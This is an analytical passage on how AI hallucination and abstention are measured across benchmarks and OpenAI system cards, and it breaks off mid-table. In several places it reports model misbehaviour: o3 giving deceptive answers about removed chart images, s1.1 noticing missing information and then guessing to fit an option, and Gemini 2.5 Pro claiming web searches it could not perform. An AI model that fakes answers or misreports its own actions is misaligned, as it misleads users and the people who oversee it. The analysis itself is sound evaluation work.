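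The figures for the newest models don't settle which model ranks highest. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, guessed more often than its predecessor when it lacked the answer, and only Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher accuracy. With a hallucination rate of 59%, GPT-6.2 Astra would need to get about 71% of the questions right to match Carbon's Index of 54. At Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68%, it would score about 49. Google has also released a successor to Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) places it third on the Intelligence Index and describes improvements in areas such as coding and visual reasoning, but doesn't mention factual knowledge.

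The hallucination rate can be especially misleading when reported alone. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' version 1 leaderboard, at 1%, but it was not among the leaders on accuracy or on the Index. Artificial Analysis compared Argon's 15% rate only with those of models that did well on its overall ranking.

### How far the comparison reaches

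AA-Omniscience's main strength is that it tests dozens of models from competing developers with the same questions, prompt and grading rules, which developers' own reports rarely do. Different instructions therefore can't explain why Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and GPT-6 Astra one of 50%, and grading errors are unlikely to produce a gap that large. The test doesn't reveal the cause, however, because the models differ in size, training data and training methods all at once, and "high" effort at Google may not mean the same amount of work as "max" effort at OpenAI.

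Scores for a Claude model can include another model's answers, because Anthropic's service can pass requests that its safety system flags to a different Claude model. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 with this fallback switched on, and the fallback model produced about 4% of the output across all the tests in the Intelligence Index. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded the fallback in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis counted these replies towards Claude Fable 5's results, while another tester, Vals AI, also published scores that treated every refusal as a failure. The blended scores fairly describe what a customer receives, but they don't exactly measure one model's knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Claude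 Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the newest model with the same fallback arrangement.

The hallucination rates are a limited guide to everyday use because the prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which few people tell a chatbot. Instructions can have a large effect, as they did on GPT-5-mini's attempt rate on SimpleQA. Models probably guess more in ordinary conversations than they do on AA-Omniscience, and the ranking could differ too, because some models may respond more strongly to the instruction than others. The prompt also demands a bare answer, so a model can't give its best guess and explain how uncertain it is, as it could in conversation.

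All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to other languages or to work that depends on local knowledge of other countries, such as their tax law.

Most of the questions are also private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident, and raise their models' scores without making the models more reliable in general. But outsiders can't check most of the answer key. Wei and colleagues estimated the share of faulty questions in SimpleQA, but Jackson and colleagues published no such estimate for AA-Omniscience. The corrections in version 1.1 confirm that the first version contained errors.

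Artificial Analysis publishes a subset of the questions. When it introduced version 1.1, it compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points. The firm had chosen the public questions to make results on the two sets agree, so the close match is largely a product of that selection. The match also can't rule out errors in the answer key, since both sets could contain the same kinds of error. The comparison may become more informative over time, because if a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on them.

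## Developers' own tests, and the report that o3 hallucinated more than o1

Developers also test their own models for factual errors and publish some of the results, usually in the system card that accompanies a new model. Unlike Artificial Analysis, they can test versions that outsiders never see and draw on real conversations with their products. But they choose which tests to publish, and can change or drop a test from one model to the next.

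In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model, o3, gave wrong answers to 33% of the questions on a test about people, about twice the 16% rate of its predecessor, o1. The news site Techzine noted that OpenAI's reasoning models are supposed to be more accurate than other models because they use more time and computing power to produce an answer.

### The o3 figures

OpenAI tested o3, o1 and the smaller o4-mini on SimpleQA and PersonQA, a private set of questions about people that draws on publicly available facts. For each test, OpenAI reported accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which it described only as how often the model hallucinated.

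| Test | Model | Accuracy | OpenAI's hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

If both of OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions, the remainder is the share a model declined to answer. The card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but the two figures can't both be shares of attempted answers, because they don't add up to 100% for every model.

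It is fairly safe to assume that OpenAI's hallucination rate on SimpleQA is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. In a later OpenAI summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues give o4-mini an accuracy of 24%, an error rate of 75% and an abstention rate of 1%. They take these figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where the same 75% appears as the hallucination rate. The PersonQA rate is probably calculated the same way, though OpenAI's cards don't confirm it.

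### Did o3 just answer more questions?

According to OpenAI, o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The PersonQA figures fit this explanation, because correct and wrong answers both rose. If the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, then per 100 questions o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, and declined to answer 29 fewer. If the rate is a share of attempted answers, wrong answers rose from about 9 to about 29 per 100 questions.

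On SimpleQA, o3 gave two more correct answers and seven more wrong answers per 100 questions than o1. OpenAI calls the effect on SimpleQA minor. But o1 already answered 91% of the questions, so o3 had little room to answer more. It had more room on PersonQA, where o1 had declined more than a third of the questions.

The statement that o3 hallucinated twice as much as o1 is accurate for PersonQA, but it leaves out that o3 also gave more correct answers. When the models answered, o1 was right about 75% of the time and o3 about 64%. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26. With a penalty below about 0.7 points, o3 would score higher.

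OpenAI's explanation describes what o3 did, but not whether it knew more than o1 or was just more willing to guess. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause. The totals also don't show whether o3 repeated all of o1's correct answers and added new ones, or got some questions wrong that o1 had answered correctly. Question-by-question results would be needed to tell.

The comparison is also not evidence that reasoning makes models hallucinate, since o1 and o3 are both reasoning models. Results on PersonQA also varied widely between models without reasoning training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card (2025) listed hallucination rates of 52% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5. Experiments that change the amount of reasoning in a single model are a better test of whether reasoning causes hallucination.

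GPT-4.5's result also shows that a model can give few wrong answers without declining many questions. It got 78% of the PersonQA questions right and, if the rates are shares of all questions, declined only 3%. In the same card, o1 had nearly the same hallucination rate, 20%, but got 55% right and, on the same assumption, declined 25%.

OpenAI explained o4-mini's 48% rate separately, writing that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. This accounts for only part of the difference from o1. Per 100 PersonQA questions, o4-mini gave 11 fewer correct answers than o1 but 32 more wrong ones. Most of the additional wrong answers came about because o4-mini declined fewer questions.

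### The same models with different scores

The increase from o1 to o3 is smaller when measured from the o1 result in the GPT-4.5 card, published less than two months earlier.

| Model on PersonQA | Published | Accuracy | OpenAI's hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | February 2025 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| o1 | April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% |

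Compared with o1's February figures, o3 gave four more correct answers per 100 questions and 13 more wrong ones. Its hallucination rate was 65% higher than o1's, rather than about double. OpenAI's explanation would still hold, because correct and wrong answers both increased, but the balance between the two increases looks less favorable to o3.

Between February and April, o1's correct and wrong answers both fell, and it declined to answer more often. When it did answer, it was right 73% of the time in February and 75% in April. The later o1 therefore seems to have been more cautious, not more or less knowledgeable. In the April card, OpenAI notes that results for models already in use come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those at launch. An update to o1 could explain the change, but so could different instructions, a different effort setting, a new grader or a revised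 set of questions. The two cards don't contain enough detail to determine the cause.

The SimpleQA results also changed. o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong in the April card, and 54% right and 46% wrong in the GPT-5 card four months later. o4-mini's accuracy rose from 20% to 24% between the two cards. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so random variation between runs should rarely shift a score by more than two or three points. The models or the test procedure had therefore probably changed.

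Comparisons between models are therefore safest when the figures come from the same card. GPT-5's main reasoning model gave 11 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o3 did in the April figures, but six fewer than o3 did in the newer figures on the GPT-5 card.

### GPT-5 and the models that declined

OpenAI made reducing hallucinations a goal of GPT-5's training. ChatGPT can search the web by default, but many developers who build on OpenAI's models don't give them a search tool, so the company also worked on answers that rely on the model's own knowledge.

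The GPT-5 card, published in August 2025, includes closed-book SimpleQA results for seven models. GPT-5-thinking is the main reasoning model, and it has smaller versions called mini and nano. GPT-5-main is a faster model for most everyday questions. The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
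| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |
| GPT-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |

Kalai and colleagues compared GPT-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini to illustrate how accuracy scores hide guessing. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gave two more correct answers but 49 more wrong ones. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing.

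GPT-5-thinking-mini does weaken OpenAI's earlier explanation for o4-mini, though. It got about as few questions right as o4-mini but gave only about a third as many wrong answers. A lack of knowledge limits how many questions a model can get right, but the model can still decline to answer the rest.

This pair is the most favourable example in the table. The main model improved much less, and OpenAI calls the change from o3 to GPT-5-thinking slight. GPT-5-thinking still attempted 95% of the questions and got 40% wrong, although OpenAI states in its published rules for its models that expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be incorrect.

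Kalai and colleagues suggest one reason a small model might decline more readily. A model that has no ability in Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one that has some ability must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. That could help explain why mini and nano declined more than half the questions and GPT-5-thinking only 5%. It doesn't explain why o4-mini, which is also small, declined almost none. A difference in training more likely explains the gap between o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, but OpenAI doesn't identify which change produced it in its published account.

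OpenAI did describe how it taught GPT-5-thinking to admit failure on other kinds of task. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, such as coding without the necessary network access, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. When researchers removed the images from questions about charts, o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time and GPT-5-thinking 9%. The improvement over o3 was far smaller on AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary information. GPT-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases in which it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3.

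A model that reports a missing image evidently won't always report that it lacks a fact. It can check whether it has received an image, but when it recalls a birthday, it may have little to distinguish a wrong date from the right one.

### Long answers and real conversations

SimpleQA was a minor part of the GPT-5 card's section on hallucinations. OpenAI put more emphasis on longer answers, where the improvement was much larger.

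In one test, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. Another language model, also with web access, checked the responses for factual errors. GPT-5-thinking's share of factual claims with errors was 65% lower than o3's, and it gave 78% fewer responses with at least one major error. GPT-5-main improved less over GPT-4o, by 26% and 44% on the same measures.

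To check the grader, people independently assessed some of the claims and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than people did. Random grading mistakes would usually make two models look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created differences of 65% or 78%. But a grading bias towards one model's style could still distort the result.

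OpenAI also tested long answers without search, which is closer to a closed-book test. The prompts came from LongFact, which asks for detailed responses about objects or concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. The grader, o3, listed the factual claims in each response, then searched the web to mark each one true, false or unsure. GPT-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without search.

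On SimpleQA, by contrast, wrong answers fell by only about 13%, from 46 to 40 per 100 questions. Part of the reason may be that a model writing a long response can leave out a date it isn't sure of, and an error rate per claim doesn't count the omission. A SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact, so a model that doesn't know the answer has to guess or decline. SimpleQA's bias towards questions that earlier OpenAI models got wrong may contribute too.

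Using o3 to grade its own responses is a weakness, but it probably doesn't exaggerate the improvement. If the grader relied on some of the same false information as o3 and didn't correct it by searching, it would miss errors in o3's answers and make the older model look better.

The GPT-5 card's section on hallucinations doesn't include PersonQA, the test on which o3 hallucinated much more than o1. OpenAI may have had good reasons to replace it, since questions about people are only a small part of what users ask. But without PersonQA results, readers can't tell from the card whether the new models reversed that increase.

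### What the GPT-6 cards measure

By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped SimpleQA too. The hallucination section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. OpenAI removed identifying details, had the new model respond to the conversations, and measured how often a response contained any factual error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged.

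OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. The improvement was especially large when the model was set to respond very quickly with little reasoning. A chart shows the results, but the accompanying text gives no percentages.

The test has the advantage of using questions that people really asked, and no outside tester has access to a comparable collection. However, it includes only errors that users flagged, so it misses false answers that were too convincing for anyone to notice, which are arguably the most harmful.

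Choosing conversations where earlier models failed also gives a new model an advantage. If two models make errors equally often but on different questions, a test made up of questions that one got wrong will make the other look better. The card doesn't specify which earlier models produced the flagged errors, so the size of this effect is unknown. OpenAI does warn that the conversations are especially prone to hallucination and that error rates on them should be much higher than in ordinary use.

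Neither measure separates correct answers from declined ones, which is the bigger problem for judging how often models abstain. A response that declines to answer contains no factual error, so a model could improve on both measures by knowing more or by declining more. The GPT-5 card included enough information to distinguish these two causes on SimpleQA.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from early October, lists the same test, and no other, under hallucinations. So does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Using one test makes the models' results easier to compare, provided that OpenAI doesn't change the conversations or the grader.

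Outsiders can still run public tests on the new models, but Epoch AI's runs of SimpleQA Verified ask for a best guess, so they don't show how often models would decline to answer. Artificial Analysis's figures do show this for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### A hallucination rate that changed twice

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included a percentage, but it changed twice within about a day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page from September 3 with the version online the next day.

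| Version of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4 | 4.2% | 12.2% |

Sol's hallucination rate is about three times Astra's in the first and last versions, and almost five times Astra's in the middle version. The revisions change the size of the claimed improvement, but Astra has the lower rate in all three.

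OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. It described the revisions as fixes meant to give the best estimate of how the available model performs. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that scores changed around a launch, because the model and the test setup often keep changing until the last few days. This reasonably explains a revision, but a variation of a few points is large relative to a rate of 4.2%.

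Chen would like companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI does some of this in its system cards. When it corrected Astra's results on a set of health tests on September 22, it recorded the date in the card's change log and explained that the earlier tests had been misconfigured.

OpenAI published less detail about the hallucination test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of a two-point change could be due to chance. OpenAI also says in the announcement that its scores are the best achieved at any effort setting, so people who use another setting may get worse results.

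Astra's 4.2% is not comparable with its 51% hallucination rate on the first version of AA-Omniscience, because that rate is not a share of all questions. Astra answered about 19% of all the questions on that test incorrectly. The gap between 4.2% and 19% could come from differences in question difficulty, instructions or access to search.

OpenAI continued to promote factual accuracy later in September, when *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* described Astra's factuality as state of the art and gave the subject its own section. OpenAI's November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has no section on factuality.

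## Experiments that change one setting: reasoning, effort and instructions

Comparing o1 with o3 doesn't show why wrong answers increased, and comparisons of any two released models have the same problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both reason before they answer. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Sol had a hallucination rate of 92% on AA-Omniscience and Astra had a rate of 51%, both at maximum effort. Astra's accuracy was four percentage points higher. These results work out to about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions for Sol and 19 for Astra. The two models may differ in size, training data and training methods, and any of these could explain the drop.

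Researchers can exclude most of these differences by starting from a single model. They can train it further to reason, switch its reasoning on and off, or change its effort setting or instructions.

### Training a model to reason

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that other developers had built them from. Its 20 datasets include questions that a model should answer directly and more than 35,000 that it should not. Some of these have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise (when did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*?) or lack essential information, such as the weight of a dog that needs a dose of medicine. For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems from well-known tests and deleted everything before the final question.

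The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. A small language model graded the replies and matched human judgements 88% of the time. It counted a reply as an abstention if the reply expressed doubt, asked for clarification or corrected the premise, a looser standard than SimpleQA's "not attempted". Accuracy in the table covers only answerable questions.

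| Model | Version | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | before reasoning training | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | after reasoning training | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | before reasoning training | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B | after reasoning training | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| o1 | starting model not public | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Both models became more accurate but abstained much less. Kirichenko and colleagues report that abstention fell by 24% on average, which matches the average of the 20 and 28 percentage point drops in the table. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training usually helps most.

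OpenAI's o1 was about as accurate as the other two reasoning models, but its recall was no lower than that of Llama 3.3 without reasoning training. A model can evidently reason well without losing the ability to abstain. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether reasoning training lowered o1's recall, because they don't have access to the model OpenAI started from.

The developer of the Tülu 3 models published copies from successive stages of training, which allows a finer comparison. In the 70-billion-parameter version, training on preferences between responses raised recall from 0.57 to 0.67. The next stage, which rewarded correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, lowered recall to 0.66 and left accuracy at 0.79. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the same stage lowered recall from 0.53 to 0.51. These decreases would be expected if rewarding correct answers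 encourages guessing, but they are tiny compared with the drops of 20 and 28 points. The gain from preference training also counts against the view that such training mainly rewards confidence.

Part of the larger drops may come from the test procedure. When s1.1 finished reasoning or reached its reasoning limit, the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" before its reply, which may have made it less likely to abstain.

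The written reasoning suggests, though, that format isn't the only problem. One question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is three metres above the ground, but no longer gives the ladder's length. s1.1 wrote several times in its reasoning that the length was missing. It then tried five metres, six metres and other values to find one that matched a multiple-choice option. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final answers.

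These results don't transfer directly to SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience. A careful reader can see that the ladder problem is incomplete, but a model can only sensibly decline a complete question, such as one about a stranger's birthday, by detecting that it lacks the answer.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Many models from 2025 and 2026 can answer with or without reasoning, so testers can compare the two modes on rare facts. For *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a team from the Beijing research institute BAAI and Peking University wrote more than 100 short questions from their own fields and kept 39, including one about how many goals Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League. The team asked each model every question four times and graded the responses with SimpleQA's instructions.

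DeepSeek-V3.1 got 71.2% right with reasoning and 67.9% without, and it never declined a question in either mode. The 3.3-point difference is little more than one question out of 39, and the standard deviation between runs was 3.2 points with reasoning and 4.9 without. Those standard deviations don't show how much the results would vary with a different set of questions. On this evidence alone, reasoning may have made no difference to the model's accuracy.

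Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 leaderboard allows the same kind of comparison on the 6,000 questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience. Each cell below gives the figure without reasoning, then with it. The wrong-answer shares are calculated from the other two measures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23% → 29% | 84% → 80% | 64% → 57% |
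| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% → 22% | 41% → 29% | 32% → 22% |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | 29% → 38% | 90% → 51% | 64% → 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% → 34% | 48% → 65% | 37% → 42% |
| GLM-4.6 | 21% → 27% | 66% → 95% | 52% → 69% |

The question set is large enough to show clearly that reasoning helped DeepSeek V3.1. With reasoning, the model gave about six more correct answers and about seven fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The share of questions it declined or got partly right barely changed, so it mostly replaced wrong answers with right ones.

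With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy stayed the same, but it gave about ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions because it declined more often. The FlagEval team found a similar pattern on its small test. Reasoning raised the model's abstentions from 7.7% to 14.7%, while wrong answers fell from 20.5% to 16.7% and correct ones from 71.8% to 68.6%. GPT-5.1 became more accurate and also halved its wrong answers.

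Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.6 guessed more when they reasoned. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, reasoning still raised Kimi K2.5's score, since it gained about 11 correct answers and added between five and six wrong ones. GLM-4.6 gained between six and seven correct answers and added about 17 wrong ones.

### More effort

An effort setting can greatly change how long a model works. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took about three seconds to begin its answer at low effort, 37 seconds at high and 200 seconds at max.

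Jackson and colleagues' March figures include several settings for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026, and for two slightly older OpenAI models.

| Model | Setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no reasoning, low effort | 36% | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no reasoning | 38% | 66% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | reasoning, max effort | 40% | 46% | 28% |
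| GPT-5 | minimal | 28% | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | low | 37% | 76% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | medium | 39% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | high | 41% | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | minimal | 18% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | medium | 22% | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | high | 24% | 54% | 41% |

Accuracy rose at every step for all three models, but the hallucination rate didn't consistently rise or fall with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hallucination rate rose with the first increase in effort, then fell by 20 points with reasoning at maximum effort. Because the last step changed both reasoning and effort, we can't separate their effects using these figures.

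GPT-5 got most of the benefit of reasoning from a small amount of it. Between minimal and low effort, it gave about nine more correct answers per 100 questions and about 15 fewer wrong ones. Between low and high effort, it gave three more correct answers and about one more wrong one. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't get right, rose by six points between low and high effort. That rise looks worse than it is, because the number of wrong answers hardly changed while the number of questions it didn't get right fell.

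Google's Gemini 3 Pro shows even more clearly how the hallucination rate can mislead. Its rate rose from 85% at low effort to 91% at high effort, yet its wrong answers fell from about 45 to 40 per 100 questions because it answered nine more correctly.

GPT-5-mini did guess more with extra effort. From medium to high, it gained about two correct answers per 100 questions and added eight wrong ones. The FlagEval team, which also tested the low setting, found the same pattern:

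| GPT-5-mini on 39 rare facts | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | 59.6% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| low | 60.3% | 7.1% | 32.7% |
| medium | 64.1% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| high | 64.7% | 26.3% | 9.0% |

The small sample matters less here because the changes are large and the larger test shows the same pattern. When effort rose from low to high on the FlagEval questions, and from medium to high on AA-Omniscience, GPT-5-mini gave more than four additional wrong answers for each additional correct one. Someone who wants the fewest errors from this model should choose a setting between the lowest and highest effort. One possible explanation is that a little reasoning is enough for the model to detect that it lacks the answer, but with much more reasoning it finds an answer plausible enough to give.

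GPT-5.2 similarly gave six more correct answers and seven more wrong ones per 100 questions at xhigh effort, a setting above high, than at medium.

In newer models, the highest effort settings seem to change results much less. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the Omniscience Index at high effort and 43 at xhigh, according to Jackson and colleagues, and it also scored 43 at max. The three scores are within the test's margin of error of each other, but the wait at max was more than five times as long as at high. In August, Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5 at 60% accuracy and an Index of 35 at xhigh, against 61% and 37 at max. That works out to about 25 wrong answers per 100 questions at xhigh and 24 at max. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard shows that Claude Opus 5.5 got 66% right at xhigh on version 1.1 of the test, at least as many as at max.

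More reasoning didn't reliably help with unanswerable questions either. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped s1.1's reasoning at five different lengths, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy rose with length, while abstention recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. For o1, they compared OpenAI's three effort settings:

| o1's abstention recall | Low | Medium | High |
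|---|---|---|---|
| Science problems (GPQA) | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harder mathematics (MMLU) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Only the science results vary much, rising and then falling. The full GPQA Diamond set has just 198 problems, and the researchers could use only those with text to delete, so chance may account for some of the variation.

### Telling models when to decline

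Kirichenko and colleagues tested a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see and that leaves the model itself unchanged. The prompt told models to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when there was too little evidence, and to ask for clarification if a question was unclear or contained a false assumption. Abstention recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it makes models better at reasoning about uncertainty.

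Stating a numerical penalty for wrong answers has worked less well. The ten models in Wang and colleagues' experiment still answered almost every question when a wrong answer lost them 100 points, even though the confidence threshold for answering should have made them abstain at much smaller penalties.

By contrast, when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors on SimpleQA would not be penalized, it gave roughly six more correct answers and 57 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Instructions may reduce a model's caution more easily than they increase it, but the two experiments used different questions, and Wang and colleagues included some extremely hard ones.

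### Training models to decline

Terven and colleagues tested whether training could teach a model to follow a confidence threshold, t, stated in each prompt. They used Qwen3-14B with its extended reasoning switched off and asked it short factual questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA. A correct answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t points and "IDK" earned nothing, so the penalty for a wrong answer rose with the threshold.

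One experiment trained four variants by reinforcement learning, three times each, at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested them at 0.65 and 0.85. In one variant, the prompts stated different thresholds but the reward always used 0.75. If a model learns to act on the stated threshold, it should do better with a reward that matches the prompt. No comparison between variants established a consistent gain.

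This is weak evidence against the method in general, because each run used only 504 questions on a single machine. Terven and colleagues note that an earlier project, TruthRL, reported gains from rewarding correct answers, abstentions and errors differently, but with a different grader, data and training settings.

Their second approach worked better. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate how likely each proposed answer was to be right. The system showed an answer only if that estimate exceeded the threshold. For comparison, they built a simpler filter by asking the original model whether its answer was true and adjusting the resulting probabilities to match how often it was actually right.

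| TriviaQA, average of the two test thresholds | Simple filter | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Wrong answers as a share of those answered | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| Correct answers per 100 questions | 15.6 | 26.4 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The selector let through about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions without adding wrong ones, so it improved on the filter at any penalty for wrong answers. Most of the other changes in this section either raise or lower correct and wrong answers together, or depend on the model finding more facts. Grading required an exact match with an answer on an accepted list, which can mark a valid answer wrong, but the result held when people reviewed a sample of the grades.

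The selector did not carry over well to NQ-Open, a set of queries that people typed into a search engine. It still beat the simple filter but scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. Terven and colleagues had set its probabilities using TriviaQA and did not readjust them for NQ-Open. A developer who trains a model or selector to decline on one kind of question can't assume that it will decline at the right times on another.

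### When reasoning reduces guessing

The models' written reasoning may help explain why the results differ. The *FlagEval Findings Report* found that when Claude Sonnet 4 declined questions only with reasoning switched on, the reasoning usually began by noting that the answer might require a search and that it should be careful. The report also used GPT-4.1-mini to label the reasoning of 12 models on the rare-fact questions. GPT-4.1-mini judged that the certainty expressed in the reasoning didn't match the answer in 22% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and about two-thirds for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely left doubts out of its answers, because its reasoning seldom expressed any. In 40% of cases, the summary of its reasoning claimed that it had searched the web, which it had no means of doing.

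Reasoning seems to reduce wrong answers when it helps a model recall a fact, as with DeepSeek V3.1, or when the model notices a gap in its knowledge and acts on it, as Claude Sonnet 4 did. Reasoning adds wrong answers when the model guesses instead, as s1.1 did with the ladder.

Reasoning can make a model guess more or less often, and the direction probably depends on how the developer trained the model. Z AI developed both GLM-4.6 and its later relative GLM-5, but reasoning raised GLM-4.6's hallucination rate from 66% to 95% and lowered GLM-5's from 44% to 34%. Both models became more accurate with reasoning.

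Even a comparison within one model is not perfectly controlled. A developer may train a model to behave differently with reasoning on, or at each effort setting, so changing the setting can also change the model's trained tendency to decline to answer. Cutting off s1.1's reasoning at set lengths comes closer to changing only the amount of reasoning. But that experiment used mathematics problems with missing information, so it is poor evidence about why o3 gave more wrong answers than o1 to questions about people.

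## How rankings change when wrong answers cost points

Raising a model's effort setting often increases both its correct and wrong answers, so whether the change is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Many choices between models also depend on that penalty. Testers usually publish a separate ranking for each measure, but readers can calculate a model's score at any penalty from its accuracy and hallucination rate.

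To get the score, multiply the wrong-answer share by the penalty and subtract the result from accuracy.

Calculating a model's score after penalties from its hallucination rate requires the right denominator. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, and reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. That definition doesn't fit the figures, because if 88% of all answers were wrong, at most 12% could be right. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, its score is 13 or 14, consistent with the Index of 13 in the same article.

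### Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra

Based on figures from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 7.5% of the questions on the first version of AA-Omniscience (15% of the 50% it didn't get right). GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, gave wrong answers to about 18.9% (51% of the 37% it didn't get right).

| Penalty per wrong answer | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
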